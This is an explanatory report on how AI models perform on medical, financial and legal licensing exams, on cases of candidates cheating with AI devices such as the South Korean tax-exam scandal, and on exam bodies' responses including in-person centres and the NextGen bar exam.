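An exam question removes most of these difficulties. In the Spanish question about a 17-year-old's knee, the examiners had already chosen to mention the boy's age, the three months of pain and the minor injury. In a consultation, the doctor has to get those facts from the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls the distance between a patient's first words and a finished case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history, which provides much of the information needed for a diagnosis. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the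 diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the history, before any examination or tests, matched the final one in 66 cases.

The trial had no group who consulted a doctor, so it can't show that doctors would have done better with the same participants. The participants were also acting out a written scenario, whereas a real patient can answer follow-up questions about symptoms the scenario doesn't cover.

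Who uses the model also matters. In a randomised trial with 68 medical students, those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of rheumatology cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one, according to *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model were correct, compared with none of those without one. The students were about four years into their course, so they probably knew which findings to give the model and how to judge its answers.

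Better chatbot design may help people without that training. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) describes a Google trial in which 802 US adults prepared for medical appointments in the company's health app. Some used an ordinary chatbot. Others used one built on the same model that followed a set workflow to gather their medical background, explain what to expect, and help them write questions for the doctor. People benefited more from the structured version, and the advice was safe in all groups.

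The chatbot addresses the first problem in the Oxford trial by asking for details that people don't think to give. But preparing for an appointment is easier than deciding whether to have one. Google was also testing its own product. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations had no significant correlation with the participants' own ratings.

### Simulated consultations

In an OSCE, candidates must gather the facts themselves by questioning actors who play patients. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a research system Google built for this kind of conversation, in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary-care doctors by text chat, without knowing which was which. Specialist doctors and the actors then rated the consultations.

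AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. The specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures and the actors on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy. But the format favoured AMIE, which can produce long, polite paragraphs in seconds, while doctors rarely consult by typing. The doctors also couldn't see or examine anyone. The experiment shows that a model can question a patient and reach a diagnosis by chat, which the Oxford participants' models mostly failed to do, but the setting was very different from a doctor's ordinary work.

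Results in psychiatry were less favourable to the models. *MentalHospital* (2026) describes a virtual hospital in which 12 models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. The trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model, Baichuan-M2, by an average of 27 percentage points on five objective measures of clinical skill, and the experts beat it by 37. General-purpose models such as GPT or Claude may do better than Baichuan-M2, so the gap between people and the best AI may be smaller.

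The subjective ratings were closer. The best models scored higher than the experts for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22), rigour of diagnosis and choice of treatment. The experts were better at conducting the interview (4.25 against 3.72) and slightly better at writing it up. They probably scored low for empathy because they worked efficiently, asking what they needed to know and moving on. Examiners who reward warm phrases in a transcript would be rewarding something models produce very easily.

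### Cases from real patients

Researchers led from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard Medical School tested AI in conditions closer to real clinics for a paper that *Science* published in April 2026. According to the magazine Reason, they compared a preview version of OpenAI's o1 with doctors on several tasks, including emergency-room cases. At triage, when little is known about a patient, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50% for two experienced doctors. The doctors who judged the answers didn't know which came from the model.

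o1 averaged 89% on five written cases about what to do next for a patient, while doctors averaged 34%. That gap is wider than the gap on any exam, and o1 was already an old model when the results were published.

These results make some of the earlier pessimism outdated. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, from 2025, cites a large study in which models gave poor recommendations for real emergency-room patients. Diagnosis and recommendations are different tasks, so the *Science* paper doesn't refute that study, but the failures of older models on messy real cases don't show that newer models will fail on them too.

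The Oxford result is less likely to become outdated as models improve, because it concerns how people and models communicate, and a model that knows more medicine doesn't necessarily ask better questions. The three chatbots in that trial date from 2024, though, and newer ones may well get more information from their users. In the *Science* emergency cases, by contrast, hospital staff had already spoken to the patient and written down what they learned.

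### What examiners could change

AMIE's ratings show that replacing multiple-choice questions with simulated consultations wouldn't produce a test that only people can pass. A machine could take a consultation by text chat about as easily as a written paper. Holding the consultation in person makes it easier to know that the performance is the candidate's own, because the candidate also has to examine the patient physically and an examiner can see whether they are reading answers off a screen.

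The better reason for using consultations is that they test whether candidates can take a history, which multiple-choice questions supply. That is plausible, but these studies don't show that consultation scores predict patients' outcomes. Supervisors' ratings also covered more of a doctor's work than the written exam did, yet in Gray and colleagues' study only the exam scores predicted deaths. Judges differ in how they rate a complex performance, and a station with one actor tests very little of medicine. A board that replaced its written paper with consultations would give up the part with better evidence behind it.

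The United States medical licensing exam (USMLE) used to include a test with actors playing patients, Step 2 Clinical Skills. The pandemic interrupted it, and the organisers ended it in 2021. The remaining parts are mostly multiple choice, the format on which AI models now do best.

Examiners would also have to decide which parts of the consultation doctors will still do themselves. If a chatbot like Google's collects the patient's background before the appointment, the doctor will often start from the chatbot's summary. An exam could give candidates such a summary with an important fact missing, then test whether they find it by questioning the actor playing the patient.

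## Accountancy exams and cheating with AI

Accountants and financial analysts qualify mainly through written exams, and current models pass those too. The most thorough evidence is on the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams for investment professionals. Level I has 180 standalone multiple-choice questions, Level II has multiple-choice questions based on case studies, and Level III adds written answers. In 2023, ChatGPT failed Levels I and II, while GPT-4 passed Level I but failed Level II.

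In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave newer models 980 mock questions covering all three levels. The questions for Levels I and II came from the CFA Institute's practice papers, and those for Level III came from AnalystPrep, a commercial publisher. The table shows how the models scored when told to reason step by step.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
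| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 92.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.9% | 86.4% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8% | 89.8% | 74.2% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 72.0% |

The CFA Institute doesn't publish its pass mark, which varies with the difficulty of the exam, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025). Patel and colleagues therefore used estimates from earlier work: 70% overall for Level I, 60% for Level II and an average of 63% for Level III. By these estimates, all six newer models passed every level. Their lowest Level III average was GPT-5's 73.4%, so the Level III estimate would have to be about ten points too low for any of them to have failed that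 level.

The models were weakest on professional ethics. On Level II, all six newer models answered all 24 questions on quantitative methods and economics correctly. On the 24 ethics questions, the best of them made four mistakes, and Grok and DeepSeek made 11 each. The borrowed pass rule requires at least half marks in every topic, so Grok and DeepSeek would both have failed with two more wrong ethics answers each.

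In one ethics question, an analyst and his supervisor build a portfolio tool for their own use and show it to their firm's research director, who says the firm has no need for it. They sell it to a pension manager and tell the firm about the sale. GPT-5 answered that both had broken the rules because they had no written consent beforehand. The official answer is that neither had, because they had been open with their employer and offered it the tool first. GPT-5 had the relevant rules right but gave too little weight to the order of events.

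The written scores are less reliable than the others because OpenAI's o4-mini marked the answers. Model graders tend to favour long answers, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's written score rose from 86.6% to 92.0% when it was prompted to reason step by step, which also makes answers longer. But in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025), people also marked Level III essays, and the leading models passed under both kinds of marking.

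Patel and colleagues conclude that these models surpass the expertise required of entry-level to mid-level financial analysts, but their results show only that the models pass mock exams. The study has no scores from human candidates, and the CFA Institute requires a degree and three years' professional experience as well as exam passes. For exam bodies, the more urgent problem is that candidates can now carry an AI model that can pass their exams.

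### ACCA brings its students back to exam centres

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) has 257,900 members and more than 500,000 students worldwide, according to The Accountant. Students qualify by passing each paper and don't compete for places. When the pandemic closed exam halls, ACCA let them sit papers at home under remote invigilation. Candidates in remotely invigilated exams usually work on their own computers while an invigilator watches them through the camera and can see their screens.

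Remote invigilation is vulnerable to cheating because the candidate controls the room and the invigilator sees only what is in front of the camera. The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams* reports that one student told the Financial Times a friend had photographed exam questions and given them to a chatbot.

ACCA decided to end most remote exams. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating systems were advancing faster than safeguards, according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* more cautiously cites concern about the "ongoing security of remote exams" as technology changes. ACCA stopped selling remote sittings of its on-demand exams, which students can book at any time, on 4 November 2025. It moved its fixed-date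 exams into centres from March 2026.

ACCA students in countries without an exam centre can still take exams remotely. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley's summary, *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), ACCA may also allow remote exams for medical needs.

An exception by country doesn't help students who live far from a centre in a country that has some. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports students saying that Northern Ireland had one centre and that Devon and Cornwall had none. One faced a 280-mile round trip for each exam. The magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers* reports that a disabled student asked whether ACCA would make special arrangements. Honest students lose time and money because others cheated. Some accept that, and one trainee blamed the cheating minority for having "ruined it for the rest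 of us".

Other students said they would watch whether pass rates fell in March 2026. A fall would be weak evidence of past cheating, because travelling for hours and working on an unfamiliar computer may also lower candidates' scores. Unchanged pass rates would not show that cheating had been rare, since many of those who cheated might have passed anyway.

The Law School Admission Council made a similar decision about the LSAT, the main admission test for US law schools. It had let candidates choose whether to take the test at home or at a test centre. In 2025 it announced that most would have to go to a centre from August 2026, with exceptions for medical reasons and serious hardship.

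Exam centre staff control the room, the desk and the computer, but they still have to find whatever a candidate brings in, which staff in South Korea failed to do.

### South Korea's tax accountant exam

South Korea's national exam for aspiring tax accountants has two rounds. In April 2026, a man surnamed Han answered 159 of the 160 first-round questions correctly, scoring 397.5 out of 400. In July he scored 663 out of 800 in the written second round and became the year's top scorer.

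Other tax accountants didn't believe the first score. The top scorer of 2018 said he had averaged about 80 out of 100 across the four subjects and that candidates get only 80 minutes for 80 accounting questions, according to The Korea Times' *AI cheating* (2026). He concluded that Han was "either a genius or a cheater".

The Human Resources Development Service of Korea, which runs the exam, at first reported no concrete evidence of cheating. Four proctors who had supervised Han over the two rounds told the agency they had noticed nothing suspicious. But Han confessed on 15 November in a video on his lawyer's YouTube channel, according to *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* (Jung, 2026). He had photographed the questions with a hidden camera and received answers from a generative AI model on a small device. He admitted doing the same in the first stage of the exam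 for certified public accountants.

Han said he had struggled in business after leaving a company job, and had been extremely anxious because he didn't know how long it would take to qualify. He drew attention by posting his marks in an online forum for tax accountants and describing how he had supposedly passed by studying alone.

Reports differ on whether Han cheated in one or both rounds of the tax exam. Korea Pro's *South Korea widens AI exam cheating probe as fairness concerns grow nationwide* (2026) says that he admitted using AI in both, while The Korea Times' editorial mentions only the first round. Han's confession fits Korea Pro's account better. AsiaOne's *Top scorer on South Korean tax exam confesses to cheating with AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that passing with the top score "was not the result of fair effort", and his rank as top scorer also depended on the written round.

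### An unplanned blind test

If Han used AI in the written round, the official examiners marked a machine's answers without knowing it, which researchers have rarely managed to arrange. The Polish committee probably knew that machines had written the judgments, and the University of Tokyo's own examiners never saw the models' answers. The South Korean examiners would have applied their ordinary standards, and the questions were new, so the model can't have been trained on them.

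Blind marking matters only for the written round, because multiple-choice answers get the same score whoever marks them. Han scored 663 points, 83% of the total, and no other candidate scored higher overall. On its face, the result suggests that AI-written answers to professional accountancy questions can beat those of all the other candidates in a national exam.

Han and the model both contributed to the score, and nobody can say how much each did, which weakens that reading. Nobody has published which model Han used or which answers came from it. He had presumably studied, so he may have corrected some answers or written others himself. He also had to copy long answers by hand under time pressure, which could have lost him marks that the model would have earned.

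The case also came to light because the score was so high. If ten candidates had used similar methods and nine had got ordinary marks, only the tenth would have attracted attention, making AI look better than it was on average. A planned test avoids this by reporting every attempt.

The first-round score is at least plausible for a current model. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on CFA Level I in its best run of questions. A model with that accuracy would make about four mistakes in 160 questions, and one or none about 10% of the time. GPT-5.2 made one mistake in 200 questions on Spain's medical exam, and at that rate a single mistake in 160 would be unsurprising.

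### Penalties and a review of 528 qualifications

Police sought Han's arrest, partly because some of the devices he handed over were damaged, and prosecutors requested a warrant on charges of obstructing official duties. On 3 December a Seoul court refused the warrant, finding no concern that he would flee or destroy evidence (The Korea Times, *Court rejects arrest warrant for top scorer in tax accountant exam cheating*, 2026). On 8 December the National Tax Service cancelled his result and barred him from the exam for five years (The Korea Times, *NTS invalidates top scorer's tax accountant exam result for cheating*, 2026).

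*Korea to raise ban for AI cheaters on licensing exams* (Jung, 2026) reports that the government plans to extend the ban for future cheating in national technical qualification exams from three years to ten. The maximum prison sentence would also rise to five years, more than double the present one. Heavier penalties cost little, but they deter only people who think they might be caught. Han was already risking a ban and his reputation, and the proctors noticed nothing.

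The labour ministry will also publish the scores of the top two candidates in each exam, along with averages and the distribution of scores in each subject. This would help the public spot another result like Han's, but it would do much less to expose someone who cheats only to get the licence, because a modest passing score wouldn't stand out.

The government has also opened a review of 528 categories of national qualification examined in 2026, and Korea Pro points out that it is hard to prove misconduct without penalising honest candidates. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 10,000 candidates cheated, and that a statistical check of their answers flags 80% of the cheats and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 16 cheats and about 100 honest people, so about six in seven flagged candidates would be honest. Investigators can use such a check to decide whom to look at, but they need physical evidence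 before they cancel a result, and there may be none left months after an exam.

### Smart glasses

Before Han confessed, many people suspected that he had worn smart glasses. These look much like ordinary glasses but can contain a camera and connect to an AI model, and some display the reply on the lens. In May 2026, proctors caught three candidates wearing them in technical qualification exams in Seoul, Mokpo and Daejeon, according to Financial News' *The Shape of Those Glasses Looks Strange* (2026). The Human Resources Development Service cancelled their results, complained to the police and discarded questions that the glasses might have leaked. Even one wearer can therefore shrink the question bank of an exam body that reuses its questions.

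Proctors also found two pairs of AI glasses at a sitting of TOEIC, an English test, before the exam started. Other cases have come from Japan's Waseda University, from New Zealand, and from admission tests at Yonsei University and the University of Seoul. *AI glasses raise cheating fears ahead of CSAT, putting teachers under pressure* (Jung, 2026) describes how the Yonsei and University of Seoul cases burden proctors, who now have to inspect glasses as well as supervise the exam.

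At the time of the May cases, South Korea's rules for technical exams banned electronic devices but didn't name smart glasses. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, wrote to exam boards in November 2026 about the misuse of wearable technology, and the boards must train invigilators to deal with it before the summer 2027 school exams, according to Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026).

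### The college entrance exam of November 2026

Han confessed four days before the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), the one-day exam that largely determines university admission in South Korea. Education officials had already trained staff to recognise smart glasses. The day after the confession, the prime minister held an emergency meeting, and the government announced further measures for the 1,312 test sites (Bahk, 2026, *Gov't seeks to block public Wi-Fi at college entrance test sites*).

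Candidates had to hand in every digital device before the first session. When proctors checked candidates' identities, they also looked for glasses with camera lenses or unusually thick frames, and each site had at least one person trained to identify smart glasses. Proctors who became suspicious during a session had to wait until it ended to check, so that a mistaken suspicion wouldn't interrupt anyone's exam.

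The government also wanted to switch off public Wi-Fi at the sites, and the prime minister asked the science ministry to find out whether that was possible. The Korea Times' reports on the exam describe staff monitoring Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals but don't mention a shutdown. Officials told parliament they couldn't deploy radio-frequency detectors, metal detectors and thermal cameras in time and might use them in 2027.

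On exam day, the authorities sent three emergency alerts to mobile phones nationwide. The alerts sound loudly even on muted phones, so they exposed candidates who had kept theirs. The Korea Times' *Over 110 caught with illegal electronic devices during CSAT* (2026) gives a final count of 111 cases, of which the alerts exposed 54 and other checks, including signal monitoring, found 52. Staff caught the other five candidates using devices.

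Those five cases involved smart glasses, a miniature camera with wireless earphones, a phone used to photograph the paper, and two phones in restrooms, according to Jung (2026), in *98 CSAT test-takers caught in cheating crackdown*. The other 106 candidates broke the rules by having a device, and there is no public evidence that they used it. Some may have forgotten a phone in a bag. Around half a million people take the CSAT each year, so the authorities caught roughly one candidate in 5,000, and the number they missed is unknown.

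The first licensing exam after the confession, for security instructors, had six violations among 11,554 candidates. That rate, about one in 1,900, is higher than on the CSAT, but six cases are too few to show that licensing candidates cheat more.

The checks put a burden on honest candidates as well. *AI smart glasses test Korea's ability to prevent CSAT cheating* (Jung, 2026) reports that 82.3% of secondary-school teachers in a teachers' union poll said smart glasses would be hard to identify under the official procedures. One teacher worried that merely being suspected could upset a student enough to affect the result. *Students take Korea's biggest college exam amid AI cheating fears* (Park, 2026) describes a student with horn-rimmed glasses who was anxious about the inspections.

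High schools have gone further for their own final exams. They will screen students with metal detectors, switch off campus Wi-Fi, and encourage students to wear clothes without buttons or cover the buttons with stickers, because a button can hide a camera. A student who cheats with a smart device will get zero in every subject tested that day.

### Suspending AI services in China

In China, AI companies have restricted the models themselves. In June 2025, more than 13 million students took the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. Bloomberg reported that during exam hours, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition, while Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao stopped answering questions about photographed test papers.

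This approach works even on candidates whom proctors haven't noticed, and nobody has to inspect their glasses. But it also takes photo recognition away from everyone else, including students revising for other exams and people who use it at work. Blocking only photographs of test papers would affect fewer people, but the model would then have to recognise exam questions, and candidates could object that it might easily make mistakes.

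The suspension also covers only the companies that take part. DeepSeek-V3.1, which passed all three CFA levels, is an open-weight model, so its developer can't switch off copies that other people run. The model needs far more computing power than a home computer has, and smaller open models are weaker. Gemma, which runs on one workstation, failed every reactor-operator paper before further training. As small models improve, suspending online services will do less to protect exams.

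Suspending AI features during exams suits the gaokao because the whole country takes it on the same few days and the government has a good deal of influence over the AI companies. ACCA would find this much harder to copy because its students sit on-demand exams throughout the year in many countries, and no AI company is likely to suspend a popular feature all year for one accountancy body.

### Comparing the options

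| Measure | Main cost | Burden on honest people | Who still gets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam centres in place of remote exams | Halls and staff; candidates' travel | High for those who live far away or can't travel | Candidates with hidden devices |
| Handing in devices, with phone alerts | Staff time | An alarm on phones across the country | Candidates with equipment other than a phone |
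| Inspecting glasses | One trained person per site | High for people who wear glasses | Candidates with hidden cameras |
| Detecting radio signals | Equipment at every site | Low, unless staff trace a signal to the wrong person | Candidates whose signals staff can't trace |
| Suspending AI services | Lost service for other users | None in the exam room | Users of other models |
| Reviewing scores afterwards | Investigators' time | Suspicion of honest high scorers | Cheats with ordinary scores |
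| Heavier penalties | Very little | Severe for anyone wrongly convicted | Anyone who doesn't expect to be caught |

No measure in the table would reliably stop a well-prepared candidate, so exam bodies have to combine several. Phone alerts seem to have been the most worthwhile measure at the CSAT, since they exposed about half of the known cases without any clothing searches. But they use an emergency system for a different purpose, and people who hear three false alarms in one day may pay less attention to a real one.

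A teacher in Incheon suggested blocking wireless signals to stop glasses, cameras and phones from connecting, but conceded that this might also cut off the network staff need to run the exam. Blocking signals would be illegal in Spain.

Inspecting glasses has the worst balance of burden and benefit. It singles out people for wearing something they need, most teachers in the poll doubted that it would work, and Han hadn't worn smart glasses. Signal detection applies to everyone equally and covers hidden phones as well as glasses, but a city exam hall is full of other people's signals, and staff must still work out whose device a signal comes from.

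The South Korean prime minister has asked officials to consider holding licensing exams only at approved venues with device-screening stations. Using a smaller number of permanent venues would make good equipment affordable, because each detector would serve many exams a year. But candidates would have to travel further, as ACCA's students in Cornwall already do. Exam bodies could pay for travel or open more centres, but this would spread the cost of security across all candidates through higher fees.

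The second round of the tax exam didn't provide a check on the first, because Han sat it under much the same supervision, and the weakness that let him cheat in April was still there in July. A short interview in which successful candidates explain some of their written answers would test whether they understand the work they handed in, whatever device they might have used. It would take examiners' time, though, and nervous candidates might do badly.

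### Whether the exam hall is worth defending

Some critics think exam bodies are protecting exams that may test the wrong skills. Kim (2026), in *South Korea risks winning the AI cheating battle*, argues that the government has yet to ask whether its exams reward the skills the economy will need. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a provost says that a return to analogue exams at universities would test students' skills poorly. An expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) warns that banning AI glasses won't solve the assessment problem.

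These objections are stronger for some exams than for others. If tax accountants will always have a model at work, an exam could reasonably stop testing whether they can answer 80 questions in 80 minutes without one. But clients pay tax accountants partly to take responsibility for the advice, and accountants who can't tell whether an answer is right can't honestly do that. GPT-5's answer to the CFA ethics question was wrong but confident and well organised, and only a reader who knew the rules and had followed the order of events would have caught the mistake.

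An exam that tests this kind of judgement without AI still needs a secure room. If candidates may use AI, examiners must still make sure that nobody else is helping them, and separate what the candidate adds from what the model would have produced alone.

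## Redesigning the licensing of US lawyers: the NextGen bar exam and supervised practice

American bar examiners decided to replace their exam before any AI model could pass it. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) began a three-year study in January 2018 to determine what new lawyers need to know and which parts of it an exam should test, according to its *Final Report of the Testing Task Force*. It recommended a new exam in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The designers of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination were responding to older complaints, not trying to make the exam resistant to AI.

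### Complaints about the old exam

The old exam rewards memory, because candidates answer all the multiple-choice and essay questions without any legal texts, though working lawyers look up the law. The Bar Examiner's *testing task force quarterly update 5* reports that NCBE collected views on the exam at 30 listening sessions between November 2018 and June 2019. Participants wanted the exam to test more practical skills, and some thought the multiple-choice questions demanded more than a beginner needs to know. Nearly 15,000 practising lawyers then completed a survey on the work that new lawyers do, according to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Constructed Response Guide* (2025).

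Critics also pointed out that nobody had shown people with higher bar scores become better lawyers. In a small 2021 study, the law professor Steven Foster had 16 lawyers with outstanding reputations take a simulated multiple-choice test, and none would have passed. They had nothing at stake and presumably hadn't studied, so the result mostly shows that good lawyers forget rules they don't use.

The evidence in the exam's favour came mainly from disciplinary records. In a study of 7,256 Tennessee lawyers, those who passed on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. But only about a quarter of 1% of US lawyers receive public discipline in a year, so even a doubled rate would affect only about 1 lawyer in 200 a year. Discipline also usually follows a complaint, and lawyers with individual clients attract more complaints than those who work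 for companies.

### The Nevada study

A Nevada study measured lawyers' work more directly, comparing the bar scores of 524 recently licensed lawyers with ratings from supervisors, peers, judges and the lawyers themselves (UC Law SF, 2025). UC Law SF, a San Francisco law school, took part in the study with Nevada's bar examiners.

The researchers invited all 1,414 people who had taken the Nevada exam between 2014 and early 2020 and joined the state bar, and 37% took part. Each participant named two supervisors, two peers and a judge. These people rated the lawyer from 1 to 5 on 26 skills, using descriptions of typical behaviour at each level. The lawyers also rated themselves on five skills. The researchers used each lawyer's first exam score, even if it was a failing one, and adjusted for age, gender, race and time since the exam.

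The table shows how much higher the ratings were, on the five-point scale, for a lawyer who had scored one standard deviation higher. The figures are approximate because the researchers rounded them to the nearest 0.05.

| Part of the exam | Own rating | Peers | Supervisors | Judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole exam | +0.05 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Multiple choice | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
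| Performance test | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Nevada essays | +0.05 | 0 | 0 | +0.15 |

The researchers concluded that these differences are too small to matter in practice. In Nevada Lawyer (2023), David Faigman, the dean of UC Law SF, and Richard Trachok, who chaired the state's board of bar examiners, wrote that the profession had been wrong to rely on the exam as its only test of competence.

The results for judges look more favourable to the exam given how raters use a five-point scale. Almost all the lawyers rated themselves between 3 and 5, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If judges' ratings varied about as much, a difference of 0.20 would be nearly half a standard deviation, though the real figure is probably smaller because judges used more of the scale. The researchers report that the overall score explained at most 12% of the variation in any group's ratings, which corresponds to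 a correlation of at most 0.35. A correlation near that limit would be weak for judging one person but respectable for an exam taken years earlier.

The ratings are also a questionable measure. Participants chose their own raters, and lawyers who expected bad reviews could decline to take part. The groups of raters agreed only modestly with one another. Among the hospital doctors Gray and colleagues followed, exam scores predicted patients' deaths but supervisors' ratings did not, so the weak link between scores and ratings in Nevada may partly reflect poor ratings.

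The performance test comes closest to a lawyer's real work, but it explained no more than 3% of the variation in any rating, while multiple choice explained up to 10%. This complicates the case for raising the weight of performance tasks from 20% to 30%, as NextGen does.

### What the NextGen exam contains

The new exam takes nine hours over a day and a half, three hours less than the old one. Candidates type their answers on their own laptops at a test site, in a browser that blocks other programs. NCBE fixes the number of questions and their weights.

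| Question type | Number | Share of the score | Expected time for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standalone multiple choice | 120 | 49% | 1.8 minutes |
| Integrated question sets | 6 | 21% | 24 minutes |
| Performance tasks | 3 | 30% | 60 minutes |

Some of the multiple-choice questions ask for one answer out of four, and others ask for two out of six, with partial credit for one correct answer. An integrated question set gives the candidate one client's situation and several documents. Some sets are about advising the client or settling a dispute, and others ask the candidate to correct or write part of a legal document. According to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Sample Questions*, a performance task supplies a file of facts and a library of legal sources. One of the two kinds requires a single long piece of writing, and the other has shorter questions on legal research followed by a medium-length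 piece.

The exam covers eight subjects, including contracts, evidence and criminal law, and will add family law in July 2028. It also tests seven skills: legal research, legal writing, issue spotting and analysis, investigation and evaluation, client counselling and advising, negotiation and dispute resolution, and managing the relationship with the client.

Candidates must know from memory the topics starred in NCBE's list. On the other topics, the exam may supply the law or expect candidates only to recognise that the topic matters to the case. The NextGen exam has dropped the old exam's essays, so no question asks candidates to write a full analysis from remembered rules. Candidates can copy from the supplied documents, but NCBE warns that an answer gets no credit if it copies so much that it fails to show which part is correct.

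### A flooded apartment

NCBE's *Sample NextGen UBE Integrated Question Sets* includes a set in which the candidate represents a tenant pro bono. A storm drove an inch of water through her closed windows and soaked the carpet. The property manager says the lease makes repairs her responsibility and that she should have closed the outside shutters. She paid several hundred dollars to rent a vacuum and fans, but the carpet is still wet. She has little money, needs to live near the bus to work, and wants to renew a lease that ends in two months.

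The candidate gets the lease clause, a statute and notes of the interview. Under the statute, a landlord must keep a home fit to live in, and no lease can waive this duty. The duty doesn't apply if the tenant caused the problem by acting unreasonably. A landlord who tries to enforce a waiver owes the tenant three times the periodic rent, which here means three months' rent.

The set has six questions.

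1. How does the statute apply to the facts known so far? It is tempting to answer that the landlord must pay for all the repairs. The correct answer is that the lease clause is unenforceable but the statute doesn't yet settle who pays, because nobody knows whether bad weatherproofing or the open shutters let the water in.
2. Which two facts support a claim that the home was unfit to live in? Water came in through closed windows, and the carpet is still wet or uneven.
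3. The client is afraid of having to move. What could the landlord do, other than evict her, that would force her to? The landlord could refuse to renew the lease, or end it in order to carry out major repairs.
4. Which two of six facts best support the claim for triple rent? The manager told her to rent the equipment and said that the lease made repairs her job. The remark about the shutters doesn't count, because it blames her for the damage and doesn't rely on the clause.
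5. The landlord offers another apartment in the same complex at the same rent, with two months' rent refunded but only a month-to-month lease. What drawbacks does this have for her, beyond those the lawyer has already explained? She would lose the protection of a yearly lease, pay for moving, and get nothing back for the vacuum and fans.
6. Which two facts suggest that a court could hold the manager personally liable for the landlord company's debts? The tenant makes out her rent checks to the manager by name, and the manager personally owns the building.

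Only the last question depends heavily on remembered law, because the documents don't explain when a court will hold a company's owner liable for the company's obligations. The others test whether the candidate can distinguish what the statute settles from what the facts leave open, tell the client things she won't like, and judge an offer by what she needs. The fifth question uses no legal source but requires the candidate to remember from the interview notes that the client can't afford to move.

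### Trials from 2022 to 2026

NCBE tried out the questions on larger and more realistic exams over four years.

| Stage | Who took part | What they took |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot tests, 2022 to 2023 | More than 2,500 students, bar candidates and new lawyers for the first published samples, according to NCBE | Draft questions |
| Field test, January 2024 | More than 4,000 final-year students and recent graduates from 88 law schools | Two-hour papers |
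| Prototype, October 2024 | More than 2,000 people who had taken the July 2024 bar exam | First full nine-hour exam |
| Beta, January 2026 | 1,512 people who had taken the July 2025 bar exam | Full exam with the final software and marking system |

Reliability estimates how consistently an exam would rank the same people if they took another version of it, with 1 as the maximum. It was 0.90 for the prototype and 0.87 for the beta. NCBE calls the beta's reliability strong, although it gives the usual threshold for "strong" as 0.90 in the same report.

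A more practical measure is the standard error, the typical gap between a person's score on one version of the exam and their average over many versions. In the beta it was 11.5 points on a scale from 500 to 750. NCBE recommends that states set their cut scores between 610 and 620. At a cut score of 610, a candidate whose average is 620 will fail about one time in five. The old exam also misjudged people near its cut score. The choice of cut score matters too, since 61.0% of beta candidates reached 610 and only 47.5% reached 620. Real pass rates should be higher, because beta candidates had no reason to study.

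Written answers make up about half of the score, and two graders mark each one separately. For performance tasks, the two graders agreed or nearly agreed on 95% of answers in the prototype but 77% in the beta. Agreement rose for every other type of written question, to 97% for drafting sets and 78% for counselling sets. NCBE found that teams that met regularly to compare their marking agreed more often. Double marking also exposed one grader who was misapplying the marking guide and agreed with colleagues only about half the time. Bar graders therefore have trouble marking consistently even with a detailed guide and training.

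### The first exam and the cancelled one

The first real NextGen exam took place in the last week of July 2026 in six states, including Oregon and Washington, and four island jurisdictions in the Pacific and the Caribbean. According to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), 2,640 of the 3,318 people registered completed it. Another 647 couldn't take it because the network failed at a convention centre in Yakima, Washington, and the state bar cancelled the sitting. Some sites in Maryland and Missouri also had network trouble.

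Washington held another exam on 3 September for 171 people and offered the others admission without one (Hill, 2026, *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*). The American Bar Association's House of Delegates then called for more oversight of bar exams (Law360, *ABA Seeks Bar Exam Reform Following Tech Failures*). Thirteen more states will switch to the NextGen exam in July 2027, and 52 jurisdictions plan to use it by July 2028.

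Washington may have accidentally created a useful comparison, because up to 476 people could join the bar without the exam that others had to pass. But candidates chose between the two options, and those who wanted a score that other states accept had a reason to take the exam. Disciplinary records would also be of little use to researchers, because at the national rate a group of 476 lawyers would have about one disciplinary case a year. Researchers would need ratings of both groups like those collected in the Nevada study.

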